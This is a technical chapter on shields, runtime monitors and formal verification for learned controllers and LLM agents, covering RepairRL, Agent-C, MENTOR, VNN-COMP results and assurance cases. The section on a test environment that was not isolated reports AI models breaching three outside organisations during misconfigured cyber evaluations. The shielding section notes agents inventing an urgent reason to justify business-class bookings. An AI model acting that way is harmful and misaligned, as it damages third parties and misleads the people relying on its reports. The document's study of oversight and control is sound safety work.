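### Repairing the shield at run time

A shield's guarantee fails if its abstraction leaves something out. Suppose the engineer didn't know that wind can push the moving robot one extra place. At (1,1), the shield allows acceleration because, in its abstraction, the robot moves to (3,2), where it can still brake in time. If the wind pushes the robot to (4,2), no action can prevent a violation.

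Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, repair the specification and replace the shield while the system is running. Their method, RepairRL, applies the same kind of specification repair as for controllers without a learner:

1. Spectra computes the winning region of the original GR(1) specification. The shield allows every action that obeys the controller's transition rules and stays in this region.
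2. A monitor checks whether the environment obeys its own transition rules.
3. If the environment breaks a rule, the agent pauses while a program repairs the specification, weakening the guarantees only if weaker assumptions aren't enough.
4. Spectra computes the new winning region, which gives the new shield.

They tested this on the mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest. The environment satisfied the original assumptions during training but violated one during evaluation.

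The mine pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane. The evaluation violated the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, and the repair gave the methane rule priority.

The learner also had to keep costs down. Electricity was sometimes four times as expensive as at other times, switching the pump had a cost, and high water brought a penalty. It could therefore be worth pumping early, while electricity was cheap. The shield allows this, but the fixed controllers that Georgescu and colleagues synthesized from the specifications can't adapt to prices. The evaluation results, with learners averaged over ten training runs, were:

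| Controller | Average reward | Runs that obeyed the repaired rules | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% | none |
| Learner with a static shield for both original rules | −747 | 0% | 40% |
| Learner with an adaptive shield | −765 | 100% | 19% |
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% | none |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% | none |

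The static shield in the table lets the learner's action through when the two rules conflict. Georgescu and colleagues also tried static shields that enforce only one rule, and these failed in every run too.

The learner with the adaptive shield had costs about 14 percent higher than the unshielded learner's, but 25 percent lower than the fixed controller's for the repaired specification. The pump experiment doesn't include a learner with a static shield for the repaired specification, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage over the fixed controller comes from adapting and how much from combining a learner with correct rules.

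They also used CPO and PPO-Lagrangian to train two learners to avoid violations without a shield. Both obeyed the rules throughout training but did so in only 1 percent of evaluation runs. Training had not included high water and methane together.

The 100 percent score is for the repaired rules, which are weaker than the original ones. The logic doesn't determine which rule to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues chose to keep the methane rule because running the pump while methane is present could cause an explosion.

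**Seaquest.** The player steers a submarine that rescues divers, fights enemies and has to surface for oxygen. Its tank holds 64 units of oxygen. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, down to a maximum depth of 92. The original specification assumes that it uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the evaluation it used two per step once the oxygen had fallen to 48.

After this change, some states that the original shield allows are fatal. For instance, the submarine needs 20 steps to surface from depth 80. With 30 units of oxygen, it can surface if it uses oxygen at the normal rate, but at the faster rate it needs 40 units.

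The repair kept the rule against running out of oxygen and deleted the requirements to keep rescuing divers at depths 68 and 92. A dive to depth 68 and back takes 34 steps, which would use 68 units at the faster rate, more than the tank holds. The evaluation results, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Learner | Average reward | Runs that obeyed the oxygen rule |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0 | 0% |
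| Static shield, original specification | 0 | 0% |
| Static shield, repaired specification | 75.6 | 100% |
| Adaptive shield | 58.8 | 100% |
| CPO | 20.0 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 22.5 | 100% |

The results varied so much between training runs that they don't show a clear difference between the adaptive shield and the one repaired in advance. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian kept the submarine safe but collected much less reward.

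During training, the unshielded learner spent about 26 percent of its time outside the winning region, although it broke the oxygen rule in only about 2 percent of steps. A monitor that reacted only when the tank was empty would therefore have acted too late.

The timing of the change also helped the adaptive shield. The submarine had 48 units left, enough to surface even from the maximum depth, which took 23 steps and 46 units. If the change had come at depth 80 with 30 units left, no new shield could have saved it.

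The published specification also can't be exactly the one used in the experiment. After the repair, its assumptions still require the faster rate to continue once started, but also to stop at the next step. The environment would then have no legal move, so the controller would win vacuously and no guarantee would need weakening.

### Why liveness is harder

The Seaquest score leaves out the rescues because the shield can't enforce them. The shield intervenes just before a step that would violate a safety property. The rescues are a liveness property, which no finite run can violate, so there is never a step at which the shield has to intervene.

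All four of the dispatcher's states are winning, so a shield based on the winning region blocks nothing. A learned dispatcher can then choose queue 1 forever, as it could under a supervisor in supervisory control. Georgescu and colleagues' shield prevents moves that make a goal impossible, such as entering a room from which a robot can't return to its other tasks. But the robot may still stand outside that room forever.

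The environment's liveness assumptions have the same problem. A second version of the mine pump requires that high water always eventually clears. This requirement is unrealizable if methane can stay forever, so Georgescu and colleagues assume that, infinitely often, there is no methane for two steps in a row. The monitor can never detect a violation of this assumption, so it can only issue a warning when methane has been present for a long time.

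One solution is to add a deadline. If each queue must get at least one of every three turns on a working server, the requirement becomes a safety property. After two turns in a row for queue 1, the shield forces the dispatcher to give the next one to queue 2. But the engineer has to choose the deadline, and a strict one may stop the learner from finding a better schedule.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) presents a method that enforces liveness without a deadline. The method uses a *strategy template*, which marks some actions as unsafe and others as making progress towards a goal. The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and raises the probability of actions that make progress.

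Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, adapted this method to language models. If p is the learned controller's probability for an option, their shield gives it the weight

$$w=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the option is unsafe,}\\ p+\eta b & \text{if it makes progress,}\\ p & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant η sets the strength of the push, and b starts at 1 and grows with each step at which the controller doesn't choose the option.

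Suppose the learned dispatcher always chooses queue 1, the server stays up and η is 0.1. At the first step, the shield gives queue 2 a probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. If queue 2 has still had no turn by the tenth step, the probability at that step is 50 percent. The chance that queue 2 gets no turn in ten steps is about 1.5 percent, and it tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

*Follow the STARs* also shows that the expected reward can stay as close as desired to the unshielded optimum if the controller can get from any winning state to any other. This is possible partly because liveness sets no time limit. If serving queue 1 gives more reward, a very weak push toward queue 2 barely lowers the expected reward and still ensures that queue 2 is served infinitely often, but jobs there may wait a very long time.

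### Agents driven by language models

An agent driven by a language model acts by calling *tools*, such as functions that look up an order or book a flight. Company rules often restrict the sequence of these calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule that an agent must confirm a customer's identity before looking at an order. In one test, a customer wanted to return a camera, and the agent looked up the order without first confirming the customer's identity. A second language model was acting as a guard but didn't prevent the mistake.

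Their system, Agent-C, translates such rules into logic and uses an SMT solver to check each tool call while the model is writing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate a different one. Kamath and colleagues tested it on retail and airline tasks:

| Model | Conformance to the rules without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
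|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The violation rates therefore fell from 22.6 and 16.3 percent to zero, and the agents completed slightly more tasks. Open-weight models conformed 38 percent of the time on average without a guard, 82 percent with AgentSpec, which enforces handwritten rules, and 100 percent with Agent-C.

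Agent-C's method should produce perfect conformance, since it checks every call against the rules. Perfect conformance shows that the enforcement works, but not that the formal rules capture everything the company meant. The rules are also safety properties, so an agent that did nothing would satisfy them.

Anand and colleagues also enforce obligations. In their example, an agent has to book a business trip according to a manual with these rules:

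- Check the distance before booking.
- Don't book a flight for less than 500 kilometres.
- Book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything. The distance rule is the LTL formula ¬booked W checked, which forbids booking until the agent has checked the distance. The requirement to eventually book the trip is easier to enforce than in an endless task, because the agent has to make a special call to finish. The shield blocks this call until the agent has made the booking or reached a limit on the number of calls.

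A language model translates the manual into formulas, and a second one writes example runs and labels them as allowed or forbidden. A program compares the formulas with these labels, and the models revise them where the two disagree. The formulas then define a game between the agent and its environment, and an algorithm computes a strategy template from this game. An SMT solver checks the details of each call, such as the class of a flight. While the agent works, another language model translates the task and any free-text results into the terms used in the formulas.

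The shield can give its advice as text or change the probabilities of the model's next words. When it blocks a call, the text explains which rule the call would break and suggests another call. Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. With text advice, the results were:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | GPT-5.4 mini, shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, shield |
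|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so the improvement for Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks could be due to chance. These scores are much lower than Agent-C's conformance rates because the agent must also complete the task in all five attempts.

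Weaker models could gain more. On a separate set of banking tasks, Llama 3.1 went from 0 to 76 percent with text advice. On some other tasks, it couldn't follow the advice, and changing its word probabilities worked better.

Blocking calls without useful advice can make an agent less successful. On the operations tasks, the open model Gemma 4 succeeded 51 percent of the time without a guard. That rate fell to 28 percent with DynaGuard, in which a language model judges each call, but rose to 72 percent with Anand and colleagues' text advice. Anand and colleagues found that agents often kept repeating a blocked call without advice on how to proceed.

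The shield added negligible delay. The most expensive model for interpreting tasks and results cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task. Engineers need a strong model to translate a manual, but they only have to translate each manual once.

The shield doesn't guarantee compliance with the manual, because the models may mistranslate the manual or misinterpret a result. It also controls only tool calls and can't check what the agent says, so Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks that require the agent to talk to people.

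*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The system extracts requirements from the user's request, expresses them in temporal logic and verifies that the plan satisfies them. The paper also discusses related work on robots, including Sentinel, which uses temporal logic to evaluate the safety of agents with physical or simulated bodies. Checking a plan can reveal that a required step is missing before the agent does anything. But the plan has to allow for results that the agent doesn't know yet. For the business trip, it would need one branch for distances under 500 kilometres and another for longer ones.

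## What does a correct controller leave unassured?

A synthesized controller is proven to satisfy its guarantees for every sequence of inputs that the model allows, provided the assumptions hold. The proof does not show that sensors and other software supply correct inputs, that the model matches the real machine and its surroundings, or that the guarantees capture what people want. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the most significant barrier to certifying an autonomous system is making sure that the formal model agrees with the assumptions engineers made earlier in the system's development.

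The dispatcher's input u can be true even when the server is doing no jobs. Suppose a health check sets u to true whenever the server answers a network message. If the program that does the jobs has crashed but the server still answers, u stays true. The dispatcher alternates between the queues and satisfies both GF(u ∧ c=1) and GF(u ∧ c=2), but no job gets done. The proof is still correct because it covers only the value of u, not whether the server can do the jobs.

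### Propositions from a camera

A vehicle's controller might have an input d, which is true when a neural network detects a pedestrian in the camera image. Let p mean that a pedestrian really is ahead. Synthesis can guarantee G(d → brake), but the vehicle needs G(p → brake). The second formula follows from the first only if we assume G(p → d), which means that the network never misses a pedestrian.

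Suppose the network makes 10 decisions a second and each is wrong with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. An hour contains 36,000 decisions, so the probability of an hour without an error is

0.9999³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027.

For a 99 percent chance of an error-free hour, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 3.6 million decisions. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need almost 11 million independent test decisions without an error.

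Real errors aren't independent. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, and the same network processes both. If low sun or an unusual coat makes the network miss a pedestrian in one image, the network will probably miss them in the next.

Suppose the long-run error rate is still 1 in 10,000, but errors come in runs of 100 images. A run then starts about once in a million images, and the probability of an error-free hour rises to about 0.96. But each run lasts ten seconds, long enough for a car driving at 10 metres per second to cover 100 metres.

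Correlation also affects which repairs work. An engineer could have the vehicle keep enough distance to brake slightly later, and then assume only that the network detects a pedestrian in at least one of any three consecutive images. If all errors are misses and they are independent, three misses in a row have probability 10⁻¹². If misses come in runs of 100, three in a row are almost as common as one, so the weaker assumption fails almost as often as the original. A second camera that feeds the same network may not help much either, just as extra servers didn't help when they shared a power supply.

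False alarms don't violate G(p → brake), but a vehicle that detects a pedestrian at every step never moves. A specification that also requires progress therefore has to assume GF ¬d, and a permanent smudge on the lens could violate that assumption.

### What verifiers can prove about a network

A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output. It tries to prove that the output has the property for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample. For image classifiers, a common property is *local robustness*, which means the network still gives the same label if each pixel of a given photo changes by at most a small amount.

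A tiny network shows how such a proof can work. Its input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and it has two neurons,

a = max(0, x − 0.5) and b = max(0, 0.5 − x).

Its output is 0.15 − a − b, and we want to prove that this is always positive. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 0.1, but from these bounds alone we can conclude only that the output is at least −0.05, which doesn't prove it is positive. If we split the inputs at x = 0.5, one neuron is 0 in each half and the other is at most 0.1, so the output is at least 0.05.

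This combination of bounds and case splits is called *branch and bound*. The number of cases can double with each neuron the verifier splits. The best tools reduce the number of splits by calculating tighter bounds, and use graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark with very small networks, and α,β-CROWN decided all of those. Without that benchmark, it would have decided 91 percent of the problems instead of 94 percent.

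The previous year's competition had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Since the benchmarks change, the totals are a poor measure of progress. Individual benchmarks show more clearly what the winner could do:

| Networks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
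|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A simplified YOLO object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers trained to be easier to verify | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which describe the aircraft's situation, so a property can cover a whole region of possible encounters. Verification originally took from seconds to days per problem, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

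The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is a large network, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters and classify only about 60 percent of images correctly, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems on them undecided. On the traffic-sign problems, no tool produced a proof, and the winning tool found altered images that fool the network in 36 of 45 cases.

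Networks that are easier to verify may also be less accurate. One network in the table's last row correctly classifies 83.5 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. α,β-CROWN could prove for 66 percent of the images that the network gives the right answer even if every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

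None of this establishes G(p → d). The object detector's property comes closest, but it is only local robustness, which requires the network to keep detecting the same object under tiny changes to a photo with a known label. A new street scene differs from every test photo by much more. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so the verifier can't take that set as its input.

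One way to cover more images is to generate them with a second network. In a benchmark about aircraft on a taxiway, the generator produces the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network. In 59 of 60 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that the controller's output stays within a margin of a simple linear model, and in the other case it found a counterexample. Such a proof could justify a transition rule in a GR(1) abstraction, but it covers only the images that the generator can produce. It doesn't apply to a wet taxiway, for example, if the generator never produces one.

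The verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, an early prototype. The organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The vision transformer benchmark may fail to reveal unsound tools, its creators warn, because they removed images for which they could find counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in that benchmark, far more than any other tool, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its reported proofs are weak evidence.

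Even a sound verifier may prove something about a network slightly different from the real one, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds its numbers. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs.

### Learning from finitely many samples

If engineers have no model of the environment, a program can try to learn a good strategy by acting in it. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies when such learning can come with a guarantee. Given two numbers, ε and δ, the learner must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a strategy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. For every Markov decision process, the number of samples it needs must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

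They proved that this is possible only for *finitary* formulas, whose truth depends on a fixed number of steps. For example, a ∧ X a is finitary because the first two steps determine its truth. G a, F a and GF a are not finitary, so the theorem rules out a guarantee for the dispatcher's requirements.

Their proof uses two environments that a learner can't tell apart in time. Suppose the dispatcher has two repair procedures for a damaged server. Each attempt has no effect with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the right procedure permanently repairs the server and the wrong one permanently destroys it. The dispatcher isn't told which procedure is right, but during training it can restart with a damaged server any number of times.

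If the dispatcher sees either procedure take effect once, it knows which one to use. It can then repeat the right procedure until it works, which happens with probability 1 however small p is. If it never sees an effect, it can only guess. After 1,000 trials, the probability that it has seen no effect is 37 percent if p is 0.001, and 99.9 percent if p is one in a million.

Yang and colleagues show that the learner needs at least

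$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the dispatcher doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is always enough. In experiments with existing learning algorithms, the number of samples needed for a good strategy also grew as p became smaller.

This difficulty remains even if the learner assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities. Mistaking a probability of one in a million for zero can change the learner's estimate of the chance of eventual success from 1 to 0. This problem is separate from the fact that no finite log can refute GF u. Rajeev Alur and his colleagues independently proved a weaker version of the theorem and published it while Yang and colleagues' paper was under review.

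Several changes to the problem make a guarantee possible, and one is to set a time limit. If the dispatcher has only 100 steps to repair the server and p is one in a million, even the right procedure succeeds with probability only about 0.0001, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by at most that much. If p is larger, the learner soon learns which procedure works.

Discounting has a similar effect. It multiplies the value of a success by a constant γ < 1 for every step taken to reach it, so very late successes hardly count. Yang and colleagues conjecture that this kind of relaxed LTL objective is learnable for any fixed γ. As γ approaches 1, the best strategy under discounting becomes the best one for the original formula.

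But a fixed γ can favour the wrong strategy. Suppose a quick repair takes one step and works with probability 0.9, and otherwise destroys the server. A slow repair takes 20 steps and always works. With γ = 0.99, the quick repair has a value of 0.89 and the slow one 0.82, so a learner that maximizes value would choose the quick one. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.90 and 0.98, so the slow repair has the higher value. How close γ has to be to 1 depends on the environment, which the learner doesn't know.

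A learner can also use prior knowledge, such as a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. If that limit is 0.01, then 459 trials of an action will reveal any particular outcome with probability at least 99 percent. To find a strategy that succeeds almost surely, the learner needs to know only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. The limit is an assumption that the engineer has to justify from knowledge of the machine, because sampling can't rule out rarer transitions.

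Finally, the learner can report how good its strategy is without guaranteeing a particular accuracy. In the worst case, it reports only that the strategy may be as far from the best one as possible, so the engineer learns nothing about the strategy's quality.

The theorem means that good results in training can't give a learned controller the kind of guarantee that synthesis from a known model gives. It is about the worst environment, though, so it doesn't show that learners do badly in ordinary ones.

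### Requirements without agreed propositions

A controller can use the LTL formula G ¬harm only if something determines at each step whether "harm" is true. For a rule about the order of tool calls, the program can read the relevant truth values from the calls. But whether an answer is honest depends on facts outside the conversation and on what the agent had reason to believe, and a user's intent may not be recorded anywhere.

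An engineer could train a classifier to label each step as harmful or harmless. The guarantee would then apply to the classifier's labels, as it did to the pedestrian detector's. But while people usually agree on whether a photo shows a pedestrian, they may disagree on whether an answer is harmful. When they do, there is no correct label to measure the classifier against.

The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition shows how far verification can go with the meaning of sentences. It concerns two tasks for chatbots: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognising risky medical questions. For a sentence such as "Are you a robot?", the method works like this:

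1. Generate many rewordings of the sentence.
2. Use a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, which is a point in a 30-dimensional space.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. Try to prove that a small neural network gives every point in the box the same label.

α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Neither result settles how the chatbot will treat real questions. A counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box.

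Even written rules can be hard to turn into a specification. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One advises drivers to leave a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked in a narrow lane with such a line, an automated car can't pass it without breaking one of the rules. A realizability check can find this conflict, but someone still has to decide which rule should take priority.

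The robotics researcher Joydeep Biswas argued at a September 2024 seminar that robots helping people with arbitrary tasks will have to infer what it means to carry out each task correctly. Engineers can't write the complete specification for those robots in advance. Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues describe the seminar in *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*.

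### Guaranteed-safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system affects its environment;
- a *safety specification*, which describes the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or some comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

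The guarantee can also be a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. GR(1) synthesis is a small example of the same approach. Its assumptions and transition rules form the world model, its guarantees form the specification, and the algorithm's proof of correctness serves as the verifier.

The case for this approach is that a proof covers every situation in the world model, including those no one has tested. The approach also forces engineers to state their assumptions, which others can then challenge. The definition doesn't require anyone to understand how a neural network works internally, so a learned controller with a shield could meet it for a narrow specification.

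The world model is also the part of the approach most open to criticism. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, this model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Jansen and colleagues point out that analytic models for robots are often impossible to derive or use, for example when a robot handles objects with many points of contact. An agent that talks to people would need a model of how they might react.

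Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification, so a proof that a drone stays inside a fence needs a model of the wind and the motors but not of the economy. Where engineers are unsure, the model can allow more behaviour than is really possible. This is safe, but there may then be no controller that satisfies the specification, as in the dispatcher example without GF u.

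A model can also be learned. At the same seminar, Nick Hawes and Bruno Lacerda described robots that learn models of their environment from data they gather over long deployments. The robots' planning method allows for errors in these models and uses new observations to improve them.

The guarantee can't be stronger than the evidence for the model. Suppose the proof limits the probability of a violation to 0.1 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall limit is then about 5.1 percent. A better proof could reduce this by at most 0.1 percentage points.

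Results from 2026 weaken another criticism, that proofs take too much work. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the neural network competition, deciding 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answer. The reasoning models in *Natural Synthesis* also outperformed the best conventional synthesis tool.

These results suggest that AI can do much of the work of building verifiers and finding designs that pass them. They don't make the world model more accurate or settle what should count as harm. A narrow specification avoids having to define harm but gives only a narrow guarantee. For example, a proof that a trading agent never exceeds its spending limit doesn't show that the agent is honest with customers.

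### A test environment that wasn't isolated

False assumptions about the environment can defeat any kind of safety measure. In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. No synthesized controller was involved, but the mistake resembles a false assumption in a specification.

An attack during such an evaluation is harmless only if every system the model can reach belongs to the test. Suppose a specification assumes G isolated, meaning that nothing the agent does can ever affect an outside system, and guarantees that no outside system is harmed. A controller that permits every attack meets this specification. If the network is misconfigured, the assumption is false from the first step and the guarantee no longer applies, but a realizability check can't detect the mistake.

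Engineers can test isolation by trying to reach an outside address before each run. If the attempt succeeds, the isolation assumption is false, but a failed attempt doesn't prove isolation because another route may exist. A second barrier, such as a list of permitted addresses, helps most when its correctness doesn't depend on the same configuration as the isolation.

### Assurance cases

Engineers can bring these different kinds of evidence together in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the dispatcher, the main claim might be that users of both queues get adequate service:

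| Claim | Evidence before use | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| The program meets its GR(1) specification. | Synthesis and checks of the generated code | Repeat the checks if the code changes |
| When u is true, the server can do a job. | Tests with crashed programs and broken connections | Send a small test job every minute |
| The server keeps coming back. | Repair records | Raise an alarm if an outage lasts an hour |
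| Every job fits into one step. | Measurements of typical jobs | Time each job |
| Infinitely many turns for each queue are enough. | Discussions with users | Record waiting times |

The last claim is probably false, because GF sets no limit on how long a job may wait. Writing the claim down gives users a chance to object before the dispatcher goes into service. The alarm for the server needs a time limit because no finite outage violates GF u.

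The table also shows that a proof alone gives limited assurance, because it supports only the first claim. If each of the last four claims has a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4 percent, and the proof can't reduce that figure.

Assurance cases often go out of date when the system or its surroundings change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep them current. Its example is a robot that visits four places in a nuclear storage facility and measures the radiation at each. The robot slows down if the radiation exceeds one limit, and if it exceeds a higher limit, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. A low battery ends the mission.

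Before the robot goes into service, the model checker FDR4 checks its behaviour, and PRISM calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. A program turns PRISM's results into part of the assurance case and updates that part whenever the results change. Engineers still have to link FDR4's results to the case by hand.

While the robot is working, monitors check the assumptions about its sensors and controls. If an assumption fails, the monitor reopens the claim that depends on it and attaches a record of what happened. Other monitors track a confidence score for each claim and reopen the claim if the score falls below a limit, such as 0.95. After a software update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which proofs, simulations or reviews to repeat. For the dispatcher, an hour-long outage would reopen the claim that the server keeps coming back, but the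 synthesis proof would still hold.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have put only the first of these stages into practice, and only for an illustrative mission, so their work doesn't yet show that the monitors would detect real failures in time. Automatic updates can also preserve a mistake. If the PRISM model leaves out the possibility that a radiation sensor reads too low, every new version of the assurance case will leave it out too.

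Regulators have started to address such systems. In the Trilateral AI Principles, regulators jointly call for modular design, risk management, security and continuous oversight. Abeywickrama and colleagues compare their method with these principles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace published a joint report in 2023 on using formal methods to assure machine learning.

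Collins also contributed a benchmark to the neural network competition. Its networks predict how long an aircraft component will last, so that mechanics can replace it before it fails. The properties include requirements that the prediction stay within an expected range and move in the right direction as the sensor readings change. In 2026, seven tools decided all 62 problems and found counterexamples in 17 of them. The proofs for the other 45 could each support a claim in an assurance case, but that case would also need evidence that the aircraft's sensors are accurate.
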